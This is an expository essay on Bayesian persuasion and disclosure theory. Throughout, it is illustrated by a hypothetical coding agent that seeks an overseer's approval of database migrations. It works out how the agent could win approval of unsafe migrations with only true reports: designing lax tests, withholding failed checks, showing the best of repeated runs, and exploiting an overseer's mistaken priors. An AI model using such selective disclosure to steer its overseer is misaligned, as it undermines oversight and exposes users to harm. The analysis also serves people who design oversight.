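# Bayesian persuasion and how choosing which true facts to show steers a decision-maker

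## How true statements can steer a decision

Bayesian persuasion is a branch of economic theory about influence through information. A sender controls what a receiver sees before the receiver makes a decision. The sender can often move the decision its own way without bribes or threats, even though the receiver reasons correctly from what it sees. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) distinguishes this from two more familiar ways of influencing people, changing their incentives and making an outcome easier for them to reach. Most of the theory follows *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), whose leading example is a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. An AI system that asks a human for permission to act can be in much the same position as the prosecutor.

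### The migration example

Suppose a coding agent has written a database migration, a script that changes the structure of a company's live database, and asks its overseer to approve it. The state is whether the migration is safe or unsafe, and the overseer does not know it. From experience with similar scripts, the overseer puts the probability that this one is safe at 0.3, which is the prior. The overseer gains 1 for approving a safe migration or rejecting an unsafe one, and 0 otherwise. The agent gains 1 if the overseer approves and 0 if not, whether or not the migration is safe. These numbers match Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom example, where the judge starts with a probability of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty and the prosecutor always wants a conviction.

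If the overseer thinks the migration is safe with probability p, approving earns p on average and rejecting earns 1 − p. Approving is therefore better when p is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5 the two are equally good, and the usual convention is that the overseer then does what the sender prefers. So 0.5 is the approval threshold, the lowest probability of safety at which the overseer approves.

The threshold is 0.5 only because the overseer considers both mistakes equally bad. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, use a more general version in which the wrong "yes" carries a loss of q, the wrong "no" carries a loss of 1 − q, and the threshold is q. An overseer who considers a corrupted database nine times as bad as a needless delay would have a threshold of 0.9.

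Using only two states is a simplification. *bayesian persuasion*, a LessWrong forum discussion about whether the model fits persuasive AI, includes the objection that nobody could list all the possible states of the world in most practical cases. Treating the state as the answer to one question, safe or unsafe, avoids most of that problem, though somebody still has to decide what counts as safe. A related worry is that no test could establish the whole truth about a migration. Kamenica and Gentzkow address this by redefining the state as the result of the most informative test the sender could run. "Full information" then means everything the sender could have found out, which may be less than everything there is to know.

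Now let the agent run a test suite on a copy of the database and report the result. Say that 90 percent of safe migrations pass the suite, and so do 20 percent of unsafe ones. The result is a signal, meaning something the overseer observes whose probability depends on the state. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a new probability, the posterior:

P(safe | pass) = P(pass | safe) × P(safe) / [P(pass | safe) × P(safe) + P(pass | unsafe) × P(unsafe)]

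With the numbers above, the posterior after a pass is 0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.41, or about 0.66. Out of 100 such migrations, 30 are safe and 27 of those pass. The other 70 are unsafe and 14 of those pass, so 27 of the 41 passes are safe. Only 3 of the 59 that fail are safe, so a fail lowers the posterior to about 0.05. The overseer approves after a pass and rejects after a fail.

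The average of the two posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, equals the prior of 0.3. *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* (Little, 2023) shows that this holds for any test and any message if the receiver updates by Bayes' rule. If the overseer expected the agent's report to leave them more confident on average, they ought to be more confident already. So the agent cannot make a rational overseer more optimistic on average. But it can still steer the decision by changing how often the posterior lands above 0.5, because the overseer's decision switches at that point instead of changing gradually with the belief.

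We can judge how far a report has moved the decision by comparing it with two baselines. An overseer who has only the prior rejects every migration, because the 0.3 probability that a migration is safe is below the 0.5 threshold for approval, and is right 70 times in 100. An overseer with full information approves only the 30 safe migrations in every 100 and is always right.

Little uses the first comparison, in which a message is persuasive if it gets the sender a better action than the receiver would have taken with no message. By that standard, an agent that proves the safety of every safe migration has persuaded the overseer, and nobody would object. Steering is narrower. A sender steers when it moves the receiver's choices towards its own preference, relative to what the receiver would choose with full information. The test suite above steers in this sense, even though everything the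 overseer heard was true. The overseer approves 41 migrations instead of the 30 it would approve with full information, because it approves 14 unsafe ones and holds back 3 safe ones.

The overseer still does better by looking at the test results than by refusing to. With the results, the overseer is right 83 times in 100 (27 correct approvals and 56 correct rejections), compared with 70 on the prior alone. By the other benchmark, the same report leaves the overseer worse off.

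### Lying, withholding and choosing the test

Truthfully reporting one test is only one way an agent might get more approvals, and a rule that blocks one way can leave the others open.

*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2020) gives a simple definition of lying. Suppose the language has a message for every set of states, and everybody understands it to mean "the true state is in this set". A message is a lie if the true state is outside the set, true if it is inside, and the whole truth if the set contains only the true state. For example, "unsafe" could cover two states, one in which the migration locks the customer table for an hour and one in which it deletes records. If the migration would delete records, "it is safe" is a lie, "it has a problem" is true, and "it will delete records" is the whole truth.

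This definition leaves out the speaker's intentions, though many philosophers would add that a liar means to deceive. Sobel finds some support for leaving intentions out in a study by Coleman and Kay, who gave people eight short stories and asked whether each contained a lie. People's answers depended most on whether the speaker believed the statement was false.

Sobel defines deception separately, by what the receiver ends up believing. Roughly, a message deceives if the sender could have sent another one that left the receiver closer to the truth. With only two states, a message deceives if it leaves the receiver assigning the true state a lower probability than another available message would have. A sender can therefore deceive by withholding information, without lying. An agent that finds the locking problem and reports only the checks that passed has withheld information, and it has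 deceived if it could also have shown the failed check.

This can happen even when the receiver knows what the sender is doing. Sobel points to cases where partial disclosure is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither side would gain by changing its behaviour alone. One is when the receiver cannot be sure that the sender has any information to disclose. For example, an overseer who hears nothing about table locks may not know whether the agent checked for them.

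The agent chooses which test to run before it has any result to withhold. A stricter suite than the first might pass 20 of the 30 safe migrations and none of the 70 unsafe ones. The overseer would then approve 20 migrations instead of 41, and would be right 90 times in 100 instead of 83. The overseer does better with this stricter suite, but the agent does better with the laxer one. The agent can choose the laxer suite without knowing whether a given migration is safe, and then report the result in full, whatever it is.

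In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, and the law requires him to report the outcome. They cite *Brady v. Maryland*, the 1963 case in which the US Supreme Court held that a prosecutor violates due process by failing to disclose material evidence favourable to the accused. Such a duty covers evidence the prosecutor already has, but leaves him considerable freedom to choose what evidence to look for. I expect a rule requiring an AI agent to report every test result to have the same gap.

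### Three models of communication

Economists have three standard models of how a sender with a stake in the receiver's decision communicates with that receiver. The models differ in whether messages must be true and whether the sender fixes its disclosure policy, the rule for what it shows in each state, before it learns the state. Fréchette and colleagues build a single framework around these two differences that includes all three models as special cases.

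| | Sender chooses its message after learning the state | Sender fixes its policy in advance, and the receiver knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Messages may be false | Cheap talk | Bayesian persuasion |
| Messages must be true but may leave things out | Verifiable disclosure | Same outcome as Bayesian persuasion, in theory |

In cheap talk, the sender can freely send any message, whatever it knows. In the classic treatment, *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel found that the sender divides the range of possible facts into intervals and in effect reports only which interval contains the truth, much as an agent might call a risk "low" or "high" without giving its estimate.

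That requires some overlap of interests, and the migration example has none. If some message won approval, the agent would send it for every migration, safe or not. The message would then carry no information, so the posterior would stay at 0.3 and the overseer would reject. More generally, as Little proves, a sender who always wants a higher action cannot persuade a rational receiver by talk alone. Suppose instead that the agent puts weight b on approval and 1 − b on the overseer's payoff. When the migration is unsafe, the agent gets 1 − b from honesty and b from a successful lie, so honest talk is possible as long as b is at most one half.

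In verifiable disclosure, the sender learns the facts and then decides what to show. Each message must be true but may leave things out. Kamenica and Gentzkow trace this model to Grossman's and Milgrom's 1981 papers. In the two-state version used by Fréchette and colleagues, the sender can say "safe" only when the migration is safe and "unsafe" only when it is unsafe, but can always stay silent. Receivers can therefore learn from silence too, and under certain conditions this leads to unravelling, in which they read silence as bad news until every sender discloses.

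Bayesian persuasion adds commitment by the sender. In Kamenica's order of moves, the sender first chooses a policy, and the receiver sees it. Chance then determines the state and, following the policy, the message. Finally, the receiver sees the message and acts. The sender need not know more than the receiver when it chooses the policy, because its power comes from deciding what information there will be. A sender that already knows the state can be in the same position if it has committed to a public rule, as a school does with a grading policy. In the migration example, such a sender can get more than the 41 approvals in 100 that the first test suite produced.

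The truth requirement makes no difference in the right-hand column of the table because a receiver who knows the policy works out what a message means from the policy, regardless of the words' dictionary meaning. If an agent is known to print "ready" for all safe migrations and for one unsafe migration in five, "ready" is exactly as informative as a pass on a test with those pass rates. An agent restricted to true messages could get the same effect by staying silent whenever the first agent would print "ready" and announcing the problem in the remaining unsafe cases.

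A sender can also be partly committed to its announced policy. In the framework of Fréchette and colleagues, the message comes from that policy with some probability, and otherwise from a policy that the sender has privately revised after learning the state. If messages may be false, raising that probability makes them more believable, so the receiver learns more. But if messages must be true, the receiver learns less, because the sender can keep to a policy of partial silence that it would otherwise have abandoned. Anyone writing a rule about honest reporting by AI agents therefore has to consider whether the agents can commit.

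Little doubts that commitment describes much of real persuasion and calls full commitment a stretch for most conversations, though he grants that the conclusions partly survive a small chance that the sender departs from its policy. He also objects, with some justice, to the name "Bayesian persuasion", because the receivers in the other two models are Bayesian too. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the commitment assumption on the grounds that no other form of communication gives the sender a larger gain against a rational receiver. Their model therefore sets an upper limit on what a sender can achieve with such a receiver, even where commitment is doubtful.

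### Sophisticated and naive receivers

So far the overseer has known exactly where each report came from, but real overseers often do not know this or do not think about it. A sophisticated receiver takes into account why it is seeing these facts and not others, while a naive receiver takes the facts at face value.

Whether the overseer is naive or sophisticated can change the decision. Suppose the agent runs the first test suite three times, on independent samples of the company's data, and shows the overseer one passing run if there is one. A naive overseer treats this as the result of a single run, puts the probability that the migration is safe at 0.66 as before, and approves. A safe migration produces at least one pass in three runs 99.9 percent of the time, and an unsafe one does so 48.8 percent of the time. A sophisticated overseer who knows about the three runs uses those figures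 in Bayes' rule, gets a probability of about 0.47, and rejects. Under this policy, the naive overseer would approve 64 migrations in 100 and the sophisticated one would approve none, so an agent facing a sophisticated overseer would get more approvals by running the suite once and reporting the result.

To be sophisticated, however, the overseer in this example must not only be suspicious but also know, or guess well, how many runs there were and what the agent stood to gain. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, attach similar conditions to their results on verifiable information. A decision-maker who is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables and the parties' interests may be able to learn all the relevant information even if the parties do not compete. If the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed,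 competition is not generally enough to bring out all that information.

One kind of steering works even on a sophisticated overseer. Even if the overseer knows that the agent picked the laxer test suite because it is lax, the probability that the migration is safe after a single honest run that passes is still 0.66, and the overseer still does best to approve.

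## Theory when the disclosure policy is fixed in advance and known

In the migration example, the agent got 41 approvals in 100 with the first test suite. Kamenica and Gentzkow's 2011 result gives the maximum the agent could get with any truthfully reported test when the overseer knows how the test works. For this example, the maximum is 60 in 100.

### The prosecutor's best investigation

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom example, the prosecutor's choice of investigation determines how likely each finding is if the defendant is guilty and if the defendant is innocent. The judge's prior probability of guilt is 0.3, so without an investigation she acquits everyone. If the investigation always revealed whether the defendant was guilty, she would convict the 30 percent who are.

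The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60 percent of defendants, even though she knows that 70 percent of all defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

The coding agent can do the same. It picks a test that every safe migration passes and that an unsafe one passes with probability 3/7, and it reports the result truthfully. Out of 100 migrations, all 30 safe ones pass, and so do 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. A pass therefore raises the overseer's posterior probability that the migration is safe to 30/60 = 0.5, just enough for approval, and a fail lowers it to 0. The approval rate rises from 0 to 0.6, and half of the approvals are wrong. The overseer makes the right decision in 70 cases out of 100 (30 correct approvals and 40 correct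 rejections), which is no better than rejecting every migration without reading the report.

| Test | Safe migrations that pass | Unsafe migrations that pass | Posterior after a pass | Approvals per 100 | Overseer right per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0 | 70 |
| First suite | 90% | 20% | 0.66 | 41 | 83 |
| Stricter suite | 67% | 0% | 1 | 20 | 90 |
| Full disclosure | 100% | 0% | 1 | 30 | 100 |
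| Agent's best test | 100% | 43% | 0.5 | 60 | 70 |

No change to the test would help the agent. If some safe migrations failed, the agent could let them pass instead, which would add approvals and also make a pass more convincing. If a pass left the overseer's confidence at 0.66, as the first suite does, that would be more than approval requires, and the agent could let more unsafe migrations through. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that both properties hold much more generally. When an optimal signal leads the receiver to take the sender's least favourite action, the receiver is certain that this action is right. When the signal leaves the receiver uncertain about the state, the receiver is indifferent between two actions, except in special cases.

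By convention, the overseer approves when the posterior is exactly 0.5, but the result barely changes without this convention. If the agent lowered the pass rate for unsafe migrations from 3/7 to 0.42, a pass would give a posterior of about 0.505 and the agent would still get 59 approvals.

### Bayes plausibility

A test can have any number of results with any probabilities, so there are too many possible tests to compare one by one. Kamenica and Gentzkow search over beliefs instead. A test matters to the agent only through the posteriors it produces and how often it produces each. A set of posteriors with their frequencies is *Bayes plausible* if the posteriors, weighted by those frequencies, average to the prior. Any test yields such a set when the receiver applies Bayes' rule, as we saw with the first suite. Conversely, for every Bayes-plausible set there is a test that produces it. Averaging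 to the prior is therefore the only constraint that the receiver's rationality puts on the sender.

The proof constructs the test. For each posterior m that should occur with frequency f, create one result and give it this probability in each state:

P(result | state) = m(state) × f / prior(state)

Suppose the agent wants the posterior probability that the migration is safe to be 0.5 with frequency 0.6 and 0 with frequency 0.4. The result that leads to 0.5 must then occur with probability 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1 if the migration is safe and 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7 if it is unsafe, as in the test above.

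This always works because, in each state, the probabilities of all results sum to the average posterior for that state divided by its prior, which equals 1 in every state exactly when the set is Bayes plausible. Each result also leads to the intended belief. Multiplying the formula by the prior gives m(state) × f, and summing this over all states gives f. Bayes' rule divides the first by the second, which gives m(state).

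The sender also loses nothing by sending only a recommended action. If several results would each lead the overseer to approve, the posterior after each is at least 0.5, and so is their average. The sender can therefore merge those results into a single "approve" message, and the overseer will still approve. A report with twenty findings wins no more approvals than the best pass-or-fail test.

Limiting the sender to a few messages would not stop the steering. *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (Aybas and Turkel, 2019) studies a sender who has only k messages available. The limit can hurt the sender only if k is smaller than both the number of states and the number of actions, so two messages are always enough for a yes-or-no decision. With more than two options, the limit can hurt the sender, but by less and less as k grows. For example, going from eleven messages to twelve raises the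 sender's best possible payoff by at most a fifth.

### The concave closure

We can find the best test from a graph with the overseer's posterior p on the horizontal axis and the agent's payoff on the vertical axis. The payoff is 0 when p is below 0.5 and 1 when p is at least 0.5, so the graph is a single step.

A test with two results gives two points on this graph. The agent's average payoff is the height, at the prior of 0.3, of the straight line joining them, because the weights that average the two posteriors to 0.3 also average the two payoffs. For the first suite, the line runs from (0.05, 0) to (0.66, 1), and its height at 0.3 is 0.41. For full disclosure, the line runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and its height at 0.3 is 0.3. The highest available line runs from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), and its height at 0.3 is 0.6.

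Repeating this for every possible prior gives the *concave closure*, the smallest concave function that is nowhere below the payoff graph. (A function is concave if a line segment joining two points on its graph never goes above the graph.) Here the closure is 2p up to 0.5 and 1 after that. Its value at the prior is the most the sender can get, and the sender's gain from persuasion is that value minus the height of the payoff graph at the prior.

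Kamenica traces the method to Aumann and Maschler, who developed it in the 1960s while studying arms control for the US government. The worry was that the Russians might learn something about the US arsenal from the American negotiating strategy.

*The Persuasion Duality* (Dworczak and Kolotilin, 2019) reaches the same answer using an upper bound. If a straight line is on or above the payoff graph everywhere, no test can earn the agent more than the line's height at the prior, because an average of points on or below a line is also on or below it. The line 2p meets this condition and has a height of 0.6 at the prior of 0.3, which confirms that 60 approvals is the maximum. Dworczak and Kolotilin interpret the heights at the two ends of the line as prices for the states. An unsafe migration has a price of 0 and a safe one has a price of 2, because each safe migration is approved itself and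 allows the agent to get one unsafe migration approved too.

### When the sender gains and when it discloses everything

A sender gains from persuasion exactly when the concave closure is above the payoff graph at the prior. The sender never gains if the graph is concave, and full disclosure is best if it is convex.

The agent's step function is neither concave nor convex. For such cases, Kamenica and Gentzkow give a condition that does not require drawing the graph. The sender can benefit from persuasion only if it could hold some belief that it would rather share than leave the receiver to act on the prior. This condition is also sufficient if the receiver clearly prefers her default action, so that a small shift in belief would not change her choice. The overseer in the example rejects by default, so bad news does not hurt the agent and good news can win an approval. If the prior were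 0.6, the overseer would approve everything by default, and news could only reduce approvals. The agent would then choose a test that reveals nothing, and 40 of every 100 approved migrations would be unsafe.

Full disclosure is best for the sender if, at every belief, its payoff is no higher than what it would expect from revealing the state. For the agent that puts weight b on approval and 1 − b on the overseer's payoff, this holds as long as b is at most one half, the same cutoff as for honest cheap talk. Above one half, disclosure drops abruptly. An agent with b = 0.51 chooses the same test as one that cares only about approval, because it still gains from every extra unsafe migration it gets approved.

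The best disclosure policy is also all or nothing in Kamenica and Gentzkow's lobbying example, where the decision is a matter of degree. A politician sets a policy between 0 and 1 and wants it to match the socially best one. The lobbyist wants the policy to equal α times the socially best one plus 1 − α times a fixed target above 1. However extreme that target is, the lobbyist commissions a fully revealing study if α is above one half and no study if α is below one half.

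This fits poorly with evidence that industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry more than independent studies do. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that the intended audience may not be fully rational, that lobbyists may be unable to commit to not interfering with the results, or that the real payoffs may differ from those in the example.

### Prior divided by threshold

For a yes-or-no decision, the largest possible approval rate has a simple formula. Let t be the approval threshold and A the approval rate. The overseer approves only when the posterior is at least t, so at least a share t of the approved migrations must be safe. Safe approved migrations therefore make up at least t × A of all migrations. They cannot make up more than the prior, so t × A is at most the prior, and

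largest approval rate = prior / threshold

as long as the prior is below the threshold. Otherwise the overseer approves everything without any report. The agent reaches this maximum by passing every safe migration and just enough unsafe ones to bring the posterior after a pass down to t.

With a threshold of 0.5, the formula gives an approval rate of 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, so the overseer approves 60 migrations in 100, of which 30 are unsafe. With a threshold of 0.9, the rate falls to 0.3 / 0.9, or one third. The agent's best test then passes only one in 21 unsafe migrations, and the overseer approves about 33 migrations in 100, of which about 3 are unsafe. Aybas and Turkel also find that a higher threshold makes persuasion harder for the sender in a larger class of games with several risky actions and a safe default.

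A high threshold does not by itself make the report more valuable to the overseer. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 because a wrong approval carries a loss of 9 and a wrong rejection a loss of 1. If the overseer rejects everything, the total loss per 100 migrations is 30, because 30 of them are safe. The agent's best test leads to 3.33 wrong approvals per 100 migrations, so the total loss is again 30. The overseer gains nothing from the report because the agent has adjusted its test to the threshold.

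The overseer gains if it can commit to a stricter threshold than its own losses call for. If both mistakes are equally bad but the overseer has committed to approve only when a migration is at least 90 percent likely to be safe, it is right about 97 times in 100 instead of 70. But it must then reject a migration that is 80 percent likely to be safe, even though approving would be the better choice at that moment. Kamenica and Gentzkow note the extreme case, in which a receiver forces the sender to disclose everything by committing to the action that is worst for the sender whenever any doubt remains.

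The agent's uncertainty about the threshold can also help the overseer. When the receiver has private information, Kamenica and Gentzkow average the payoff graph over what the receiver might know or want, then take the concave closure as before. Suppose the agent knows only that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The agent then does best by designing its test to meet a threshold of 0.6, which wins 50 approvals in 100 cases, and the overseer is right in 80 of them. If the threshold were equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the payoff graph would be a straight line and the agent would have no reason to prefer one test over another.

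### Why the overseer is steered but never worse off on average

An overseer who knows the test and applies Bayes' rule correctly can always ignore the report and do what it would have done without one. It chooses a different action only when that action is at least as good given its posterior beliefs. Its average payoff is therefore at least as high as it would be with no report.

The same graph shows this if we plot the overseer's expected chance of being right against its belief p. That chance is p if it approves and 1 − p if it rejects, and the overseer picks the larger, so the plot is a V with its lowest point at 0.5. A line joining two points on the V never goes below it. The first suite's posteriors are on opposite arms, so at the prior of 0.3 the line is at 0.83, above the V's 0.70. The agent's best test has posteriors of 0 and 0.5, both on the left arm, so the line runs along the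 arm and the overseer's chance of being right stays at 0.70.

The agent still steers the overseer, which would reject all 70 unsafe migrations with full information but here approves 30 of them. The report does give the overseer useful information, because without it the overseer would reject the 30 safe migrations it now approves. The agent groups these with as many unsafe ones as the overseer will tolerate. In another of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, a firm designs a product trial in the same way and leaves the consumer no better off than if she had not bought the product.

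The guarantee covers only the overseer's own average payoff. An approved action can still destroy a database, and customers can be worse off overall if the overseer does not count their losses. The guarantee also depends on the overseer knowing the test, having the right prior and updating correctly.

### If the overseer does not know the policy

A receiver can know the sender's policy because the sender publishes it, or can learn it from the sender's past behavior. For example, an overseer could learn an agent's pass rates from a long record of past migrations. Whether an AI system's fixed weights amount to commitment is a separate question.

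If the overseer is wrong about the policy, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose the overseer believes that a pass comes from the first suite, but the agent has switched to a test that everything passes. The overseer then approves all 100 migrations and is right only 30 times.

But an overseer who reasons correctly about what the agent might be hiding can be steered just as far, even without seeing which tests the agent ran. Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, point out that the standard assumption has three parts: the receiver knows which test the sender ran, the sender discloses every result, and the sender cannot fake a result. They keep only the ban on faking. Their sender privately runs some number of tests and shows whichever results it likes, while the receiver knows only the probability that the sender ran any given number of tests.

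As a simplified example with the migration numbers, suppose the overseer knows that the agent always runs a test three times and shows a pass if it gets one. The agent can make up for the overseer's suspicion by making each run stricter, choosing a test that every safe migration passes and that an unsafe one passes 17 percent of the time. An unsafe migration then gets at least one pass in three runs with probability 3/7. After the agent shows a pass, the posterior probability that the migration is safe is 0.5, and the overseer approves 60 migrations in 100, just as under full commitment.

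Arieli and Stewart prove that the sender can get the full-commitment payoff in equilibrium under two conditions. The sender must always be able to run at least one test, and the receiver must have some response that is no better for the sender than any action the sender hopes to get. In the migration example, that response is rejection. An overseer who sees an unfamiliar test can assume the worst and reject, so the agent has no reason to switch to a laxer test.

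The result concerns the sender's best equilibrium, and the receiver has to anticipate the selection correctly. Arieli and Stewart also report that Dai, Fudenberg and Pei used a related model with a stricter notion of equilibrium and found conditions under which the sender cannot reach the full payoff.

Kamenica describes another way to weaken commitment, studied by Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, in which the sender can sometimes change the result after seeing it. Being less credible never helps the sender, but it sometimes helps the receiver. A small chance of tampering hurts the sender only a little, provided the sender can get its preferred action without ruling out any state.

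### If the agent and the overseer start from different priors

So far the agent and the overseer have agreed that 30 percent of migrations are safe. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, let the two sides openly disagree about the state, while still agreeing on how likely each test result is in each state.

The receiver still expects its posteriors to average to its prior, but the sender may expect a different average. Suppose the agent thinks 60 percent of migrations are safe. It expects its best test to win approval 0.6 + 0.4 × 3/7 = 77 percent of the time, while the overseer expects approval 60 percent of the time. The best test does not change in this two-state case, because the number of unsafe migrations the agent can let through depends on the overseer's prior, not the agent's.

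With three or more states, disagreement about their probabilities can create a reason to persuade that would not otherwise exist. In one of Alonso and Câmara's examples, a politician wants a bureaucrat to put effort into a project whose benefit is 1, 1.5 or 2. The bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects. He gives the three values probabilities of 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50, so he expects 1.7. The politician gives them probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, so she expects 1.1.

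She can expect to raise such an optimist's effort by running a pilot that reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5, although she would expect a full test of the project to lower his effort. If the benefit is 1.5, his effort falls from 1.7 to 1.5, and if not, it rises to 1.83. She thinks the second result has a probability of 0.9, so she expects an average effort of 1.8. He thinks its probability is only 0.6, so he expects his average effort to stay at 1.7.

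Alonso and Câmara show that, under mild conditions on the sender's payoff, a sender can almost always find such a test when there are at least three states and the receiver's action depends on an expected value. The sender expects to gain because it can choose tests whose favourable results it considers more likely than the receiver does, not because disagreement gives it new ways to move the receiver's beliefs. If the bureaucrat's probabilities are correct, the politician gains nothing from the pilot.

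Alonso and Câmara take no position on whose prior is right, but the overseer's welfare depends on it. Suppose only 10 percent of migrations are safe but the overseer believes 30 percent are. With the agent's best test, the overseer approves 49 migrations in 100, of which only 10 are safe, and makes the right decision 61 times. If it had ignored the agent and rejected everything, it would have been right 90 times. *Changing Simplistic Worldviews* (2024) studies a receiver with a mistaken view of how two parts of a problem are connected. A receiver who overestimates how often both sides want the same action is easier to persuade and ends up worse off, while one who underestimates it gains at the sender's expense.

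### If the overseer misapplies Bayes' rule

People often react too much or too little to evidence. De Clippel and Zhang extended the theory to a large class of such errors, which *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) describes as *systematic distortions*. The receiver behaves as if she first computed the correct posterior and then distorted it by a fixed rule that may depend on the prior. The sender can still use the concave closure. According to *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), the only change is that the graph now shows the sender's payoff when the receiver acts on the distorted belief.

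Suppose the overseer moves only half as far from its prior of 0.3 as it should. Its belief then reaches the 0.5 needed for approval only when the correct posterior is at least 0.7, so the agent can win approval at most 0.3 / 0.7 = 43 percent of the time. The overseer is right 87 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for a perfectly rational overseer.

An overseer who shifts its belief twice as far as it should reaches 0.5 when the correct posterior is 0.4. The agent can then win approval in 75 of 100 cases, 45 of them wrongly. The overseer is right in 55 cases, so it would have done better with no message. Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude that if real persuasion systematically harms receivers, limited rationality may be involved.

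An agent would have to know the overseer's particular error to exploit it fully. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) uses a theorem on comparing updating rules to conclude that no single assumed distortion gives the sender an optimal strategy in every persuasion problem.

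## Theory when the sender can withhold facts but not falsify them

So far the agent has chosen its test before knowing anything about the particular migration. In verifiable disclosure, it already knows how good the migration is when it writes its report, and it can leave facts out but cannot say anything false. Grossman and Milgrom each showed in 1981 that under certain conditions the receiver still learns everything the sender knows, so the sender gains nothing from being able to withhold facts.

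### The unravelling argument

The argument is easiest to follow when the overseer chooses how much to approve. Suppose the migration's quality is 1, 2, 3 or 4, all equally likely, and the overseer moves 20 percent of customers to the new database for each point of expected quality. The agent knows the quality, can prove it without effort or expense, and always wants more customers moved.

If the agent stayed silent at every level, the expected quality would be 2.5 and the overseer would move 50 percent of customers. An agent with level 4 could get 80 percent by proving its level, and one with level 3 could get 60. Once they do, only agents with levels 1 and 2 stay silent, so the expected quality after silence is 1.5 and the overseer moves 30 percent. An agent with level 2 can now get 40 percent by proving its level. Only an agent with level 1 then stays silent, and the overseer, who can work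 this out, treats silence as proof of level 1.

A shorter argument shows that no other equilibrium exists. The agent can always get the share its level deserves by proving that level, so it never gets less in equilibrium. The overseer updates by Bayes' rule, so its estimates must average 2.5 across the four levels. If the agent got more than it deserved at one level, it would have to get less at another, which is impossible because it could prove its level instead. The same holds if the agent can make vague statements. If it said "at least 2" at both level 2 and level 3, the overseer would estimate 2.5, and an agent at level 3 would do better by proving its level.

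Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, summarise the original version, in which a seller with a good product wants to set itself apart from sellers with worse ones because the buyer then buys strictly more. The proof needs all of the following:

- The sender has the fact, and the receiver knows that it does.
- Disclosure costs the sender nothing.
- The sender can prove its exact level, using a message that is false for every worse level.
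- The sender wants a higher estimate whatever the facts are, and the receiver knows this.
- Every rise in the estimate gets the sender a better decision.
- The receiver draws the right conclusion from silence.

Unravelling can fail for several reasons. A good sender cannot set itself apart if a worse one can send all the same messages, and Escudé (2026), in *Covert learning and disclosure*, notes that several papers trace the breakdown of unravelling to this. If the overseer does not know which way the agent leans, silence could be hiding good news. Some receivers do not treat silence as bad news, which Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) studied in the laboratory in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*. An agent with room for only a few of its many facts also has an innocent reason to leave most of them out. Quigley and Walther (2017), in *Inside and outside information*, describe a less obvious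 case, where senders with the best news can stay silent and wait for precise information that is about to arrive from elsewhere, which makes silence ambiguous.

### If the sender may not have the fact

In the example, the overseer knew that the agent had the fact. Dye dropped this assumption in 1985, and Jung and Kwon developed the model in 1988. In their model, the sender may know nothing and cannot prove that it is uninformed, so an agent with bad news can withhold it and appear uninformed.

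Let quality be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the agent know it with probability q. An informed agent shows its quality if this is above the estimate the overseer would form after silence, so the cutoff t below which it hides must equal that estimate. Silence comes from two groups. Uninformed agents make up a share 1 − q of all cases, with an average quality of 0.5. Informed agents below the cutoff make up a share qt, with an average quality of t/2. The cutoff therefore satisfies

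t = [(1 − q) × 0.5 + qt × t/2] / [(1 − q) + qt]

and solving for t gives

t = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q))

| Probability that the agent knows the quality | It hides everything below | Cases per 100 in which it hides what it knows | Share of silences that hide something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 21 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 22 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 9 | 90% |

The cutoff falls slowly as the agent becomes more likely to be informed, because it depends on the square root of the probability that the agent knows nothing. Raising the probability of being informed from 0.5 to 0.9 does not reduce how often the agent hides bad news, because although the agent hides a narrower range of results, it has a result to report or hide more often.

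The overseer's estimate after silence is still right on average. When q is 0.5, it estimates every silent agent at 0.41. The uninformed agents actually average 0.5, and those hiding bad news average 0.21. Because the overseer cannot tell the two groups apart, the agents hiding bad news gain at the expense of the uninformed ones.

### If disclosure is costly

Disclosure can also be costly for the sender. A firm that publishes its profit margins informs its competitors, and it may have to pay for an audit before anyone believes the figures. If disclosure costs c, measured in the same units as quality, an agent with quality x gets x − c by disclosing and the overseer's estimate of its quality by staying silent. At the cutoff, these are equal. When quality is uniform between 0 and 1, the estimate after silence is half the cutoff, so the cutoff is 2c. An agent with a cost of 0.1 therefore hides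 any quality below 0.2, even though the overseer knows that it has the fact.

Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, show that this model and Dye's are special cases of a single one. Their sender has a disclosure cost that only it knows. If P is the receiver's estimate after silence, the sender discloses when x − c is at least P, so P must satisfy

P = average of x over all cases in which x < P + c

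If showing a fact costs every sender the same amount, we get the model above, which goes back to Jovanovic and Verrecchia in the early 1980s. If the cost is zero for some senders and infinite for others, we get Dye's model, since having no fact to show has the same effect as facing an infinite cost of showing it.

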